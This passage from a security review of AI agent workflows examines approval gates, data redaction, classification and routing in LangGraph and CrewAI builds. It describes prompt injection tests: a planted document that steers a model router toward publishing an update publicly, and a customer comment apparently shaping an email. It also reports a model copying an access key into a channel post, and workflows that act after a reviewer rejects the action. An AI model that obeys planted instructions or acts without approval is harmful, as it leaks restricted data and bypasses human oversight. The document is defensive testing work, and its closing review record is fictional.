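CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* describes a similar feature, available from version 1.8.0. When the reviewer's answer determines the next step, a language model interprets the answer unless it exactly matches one of the permitted outcomes. For example, if the permitted outcome is "approved", an answer of "Approved" still goes to the model. For access grants, the company should give reviewers buttons that send exact values, and set an empty answer to mean rejection.

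Even a correctly placed pause can fail to stop some actions. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that LangGraph's pause held back later actions on the same path, but not actions running in parallel.

#### Checking the approval in the app

The stronger repair is for the app itself to refuse the action. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that a log entry for an approval does not identify which text or policy version the reviewer approved. It proposes a component that checks the approval immediately before an irreversible action. The component confirms that the workflow passed through the required approval step, that the decision falls under the policy version fixed at the start, and that the text is identical to what the reviewer approved. Only this component holds the credential for the action, because an agent that also held it could skip the check.

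For the customer operations system, this would mean taking the posting credential away from the workflow and letting the app post only approved text. Access grants would work the same way, with each approval tied to a particular person and level of access. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design on artificial workflow plans and on 271,035 records from public datasets, not against a live approval system. Their reasoning is sound, but the design's practical drawbacks are unknown.

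#### Proving the repair

A test needs to show both that rejected actions stop and that approved actions happen. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each case twice from the same starting records, once with Approve and once with Reject. They checked the resulting records instead of relying on the agent's report. On their benchmark, a system that did nothing would prevent all 100 forbidden actions but complete none of the 100 approved ones. They also found that after resuming certain paused workflows, CrewAI 1.15.37 stopped all 672 rejected actions but failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones.

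The company should try to publish a message with the approval missing, then pending, then rejected, then expired, and finally with a word of the approved text changed. None of these attempts should produce a post. Publishing the exact text that was approved should produce one post, and a second attempt with the same approval should produce nothing. The identity team can run the equivalent tests for access grants and check the access records for new entries.

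Other workflows have the same fault. Deng and colleagues compared 59 public workflows on n8n, an automation platform, and found four that carried out the action after a person chose Reject. Three never checked the answer. The fourth followed its rejection branch but wrote "Approved" to the record. All four contained an approval step, so a reviewer who only looked for one would have passed them. The researchers chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so these results don't give a failure rate for n8n as a whole. Many workflows may have no gate to test. Tang, Zhou and Chen studied 6,003 public n8n workflows and found human approval gates relatively uncommon (*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, 2026).

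### Raw records despite a redacted view

The fourth question is whether authority narrows at each handoff. It did not in either build, because both requested the raw view on every read and passed the results on unfiltered. One test account had a note containing private phone numbers, and another had a note containing a dummy access key. In the LangGraph build's customer-reply workflow, both notes reached the model, which left them out of its email. In the CrewAI build's incident workflow, the model copied the key into a post to an internal channel.

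This does not show that LangGraph is safer, because one model was writing to a customer and the other to colleagues. Neither build had code between the account record and the outgoing message that could have removed the key.

An API reviewer who tested the redacted view would probably have found that it works. The team responsible for customer data could more easily have caught the problem by checking the tool log to see which view the workflow requested. The fix is to give the customer-reply workflow an account that cannot request the raw view. Staff who sort tickets may still need raw records, so their workflow would use a different account. Making the redacted view the default would also help, but a developer could override it in a single call.

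To test the repair, the company can put a unique dummy string in every restricted field, run each workflow that writes to customers, and search the prompts sent to the model. If a string never reaches the model, the model cannot copy it into an email. The test should include free-text notes, because field-based redaction may miss a key that somebody pasted into a comment.

### Classification taken from the destination

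The LangGraph build labelled messages by destination, regardless of how sensitive their contents were. It marked messages to the public status channel PUBLIC and all others INTERNAL. The incident in the test was RESTRICTED, but a summary of it became PUBLIC when the workflow posted it publicly. An email to an outside customer was labelled INTERNAL.

The system chose the destination from keywords in the request. When the author asked for an update on the same incident for the appropriate channel, for the public and for executives, the destination, label and approval behaviour changed with the wording. An employee who used the word "public" loosely could therefore have lowered the classification of restricted information.

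A data governance team that sets the classification rules could have caught this by asking which line of code sets the label. The repair is to calculate the label from the records the model has read. If PUBLIC is 0, INTERNAL 1, CONFIDENTIAL 2 and RESTRICTED 3, a message gets the highest level among its sources:

S(message) = max(S(record₁), …, S(recordₙ))

The app then sends the message only if S(message) is no higher than the destination allows. A summary of the restricted incident has level 3 and the public channel allows 0, so the app refuses to send it. This rule would block almost every public update about a restricted incident, including harmless ones. A named person therefore needs to be able to release a specific text. The approval step for public posts can do this if the approval screen shows the original classification.

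The test is to repeat the author's three requests. The label should be RESTRICTED each time, and the app should refuse the public post until somebody releases it.

### An imported document that changed the route

The keyword routing's one advantage was that a document's contents could not affect it. Production systems increasingly use a model to route work, so for a further test the author replaced the keyword routing with a model that read the incident, the retrieved documents and the request, and then chose the destination. This finding is therefore about the author's modification, not what the coding agent built.

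After several cruder attempts to manipulate the model failed, the author added a document that looked like routine internal paperwork and favoured the public channel. The app correctly labelled it as imported from an untrusted source, but the code that prepared the routing prompt copied the document's text without the label. Adding the document moved a neutral request for a status update from an internal channel to the public one. The missing gate made this worse, because the workflow published the message four seconds after requesting approval, again without waiting for an answer.

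The author explains that the system retrieved the document because the request contained its ID, but the quoted request mentions only the incident's number. This discrepancy affects how serious the weakness is, because the attack is much harder for an outsider if an employee has to cite the document than if the system finds related documents by itself.

The machine-learning team could have caught this by running the same request with and without an imported document. Restoring the label to the prompt would give the model useful information but wouldn't guarantee that the model uses it. A better repair would have the operator choose the destination from a fixed list and have code pass that choice to the app without going through the model. The team can test the repair by repeating the paired runs for every destination on the list and checking that the document never changes the route.

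This repair does not protect the wording of a message. In the CrewAI build, a customer asked in an imported comment for the full cause of a problem to be made public. The system's email said the company was sharing the message in line with the customer's request for transparency. The author infers from the similar wording that the comment influenced the email. This is plausible, but a single email cannot prove it. The company cannot fix this by withholding customers' comments from the model, because a reply has to address them. It can only instruct the model to treat comments as information and check how well it complies.

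### Gates in code and safeguards that depend on a model

The LangGraph build relied on the model to leave the access key out of its customer email, and the model did so. The author calls this a "probabilistic trust boundary". This may work well for a long time, but a different prompt, model or set of documents can change the result. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends that designs focus more on safeguards outside the language model that limit what the system can do.

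A gate in ordinary code usually fails more predictably. In both builds, the code went straight from requesting approval to taking the action, so one test with an undecided request could have revealed the fault. Testers need to cover every route to the action and every possible answer. Code can still contain mistakes, as the four n8n workflows did, and faults that depend on timing may appear only occasionally.

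A safeguard that depends on a model needs many more tests. Suppose the company writes 60 customer comments that contain different instructions, runs each one once, and finds that none affects the reply. If the runs are independent, the earlier formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), gives an upper limit of 4.9% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same limit, 3/60 = 5%, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. With 200 replies a day to comments like these, a 5% failure rate would mean about ten bad replies a day, even though testing found none. The LangGraph build's single clean email is much weaker evidence, since one success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

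Medical researchers use the same shortcut for side effects that do not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit as 3/n for samples of more than 30, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Thoroughness matters here too, because a program that searches for an exact phone number will miss one the model wrote with different spacing, so 60 runs without a detected failure may include several real ones.

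The runs also have to be independent. If the company ran 12 comments five times each, and every comment gave the same result each time, it would have only 12 independent results, and the upper limit would be 22%. The limit doesn't apply to comments in another language, or to an attacker who keeps rewording a comment until it works.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) illustrates how reassuring a small sample can look. When the researchers ran each prompt three times, several models had no failures on a large majority of prompts. According to the paper, this test does not assess reliability under sustained use.

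Safeguards that depend on a model can still be good. Deng and colleagues gave three recent models 100 explicit rejections each, and none carried out a rejected action. Their upper limit on the rate at which each model would do so is 3.7%, slightly higher than 3/100 because they used a more cautious formula. A company could reasonably rely on such a model to decide how to phrase a reply that an employee will read. It should not make the model the only control on granting access, because the app can easily check the approval itself.

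### A constructed review record

This record is fictional, including its roles, dates and test results. In it, a company has made the repairs above to the LangGraph build and is about to launch it. The numbers in brackets refer to the ten architecture questions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Customer operations workflow, LangGraph build |
| Review | Full review before launch, 14 April 2026 |
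| Accountable owner | Head of customer operations, who can switch off posts, emails and access grants |
| Security approver | Application security lead |
| Remaining risk accepted by | Chief operating officer |
| Decision | Launch, subject to the two exceptions below |

| Control | Owner | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts wait for approval (6) | App team lead | Five invalid attempts produced no post; one valid approval produced one post | Pass |
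| Access grants wait for approval (6) | Identity team lead | Five invalid attempts produced no grant; one valid approval produced one grant | Pass |
| Customer replies use redacted records (4) | Customer data lead | Dummy strings in every restricted field; none reached the model | Pass |
| Messages keep the highest classification of their sources (5) | Data governance lead | Three wordings gave the same label; the app refused the public post | Pass |
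| Imported text cannot change the destination (5) | Machine-learning lead | Paired runs for all four destinations gave the same route | Pass |
| Imported text does not affect the wording of replies (5) | Machine-learning lead | No failures in 60 different cases; upper limit about 5% | Exception A |
| Stopping the workflow stops all its work (8) | Platform engineer on call | All nodes stopped, but two queued emails still went out | Exception B |
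| Links, authority, sender checks, memory, logs and change rights (1–3, 7, 9, 10) | Security architect | Test results attached | Pass |

| Open exception | Temporary limit | Accepted by | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Imported text may affect a reply | A support employee reads every reply before it goes out; at most 100 a day | Chief operating officer | 14 May 2026 |
| B. Queued emails may go out after a stop | The queue holds no more than five emails | Chief operating officer | 28 April 2026 |

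| Review trigger | How the company detects it | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or changed prompt | Nightly comparison with the approved settings | The 60 reply cases |
| New routing method or destination | Block on release until somebody records a review | Paired runs with an imported document |
| LangGraph update | Change in the list of installed software | Approval tests, including resumption after a pause |
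| New restricted field in the app | Change in the database design | Dummy-string test |
| New link or write tool | Nightly comparison with the approved settings | Approval tests for every action the link can cause |
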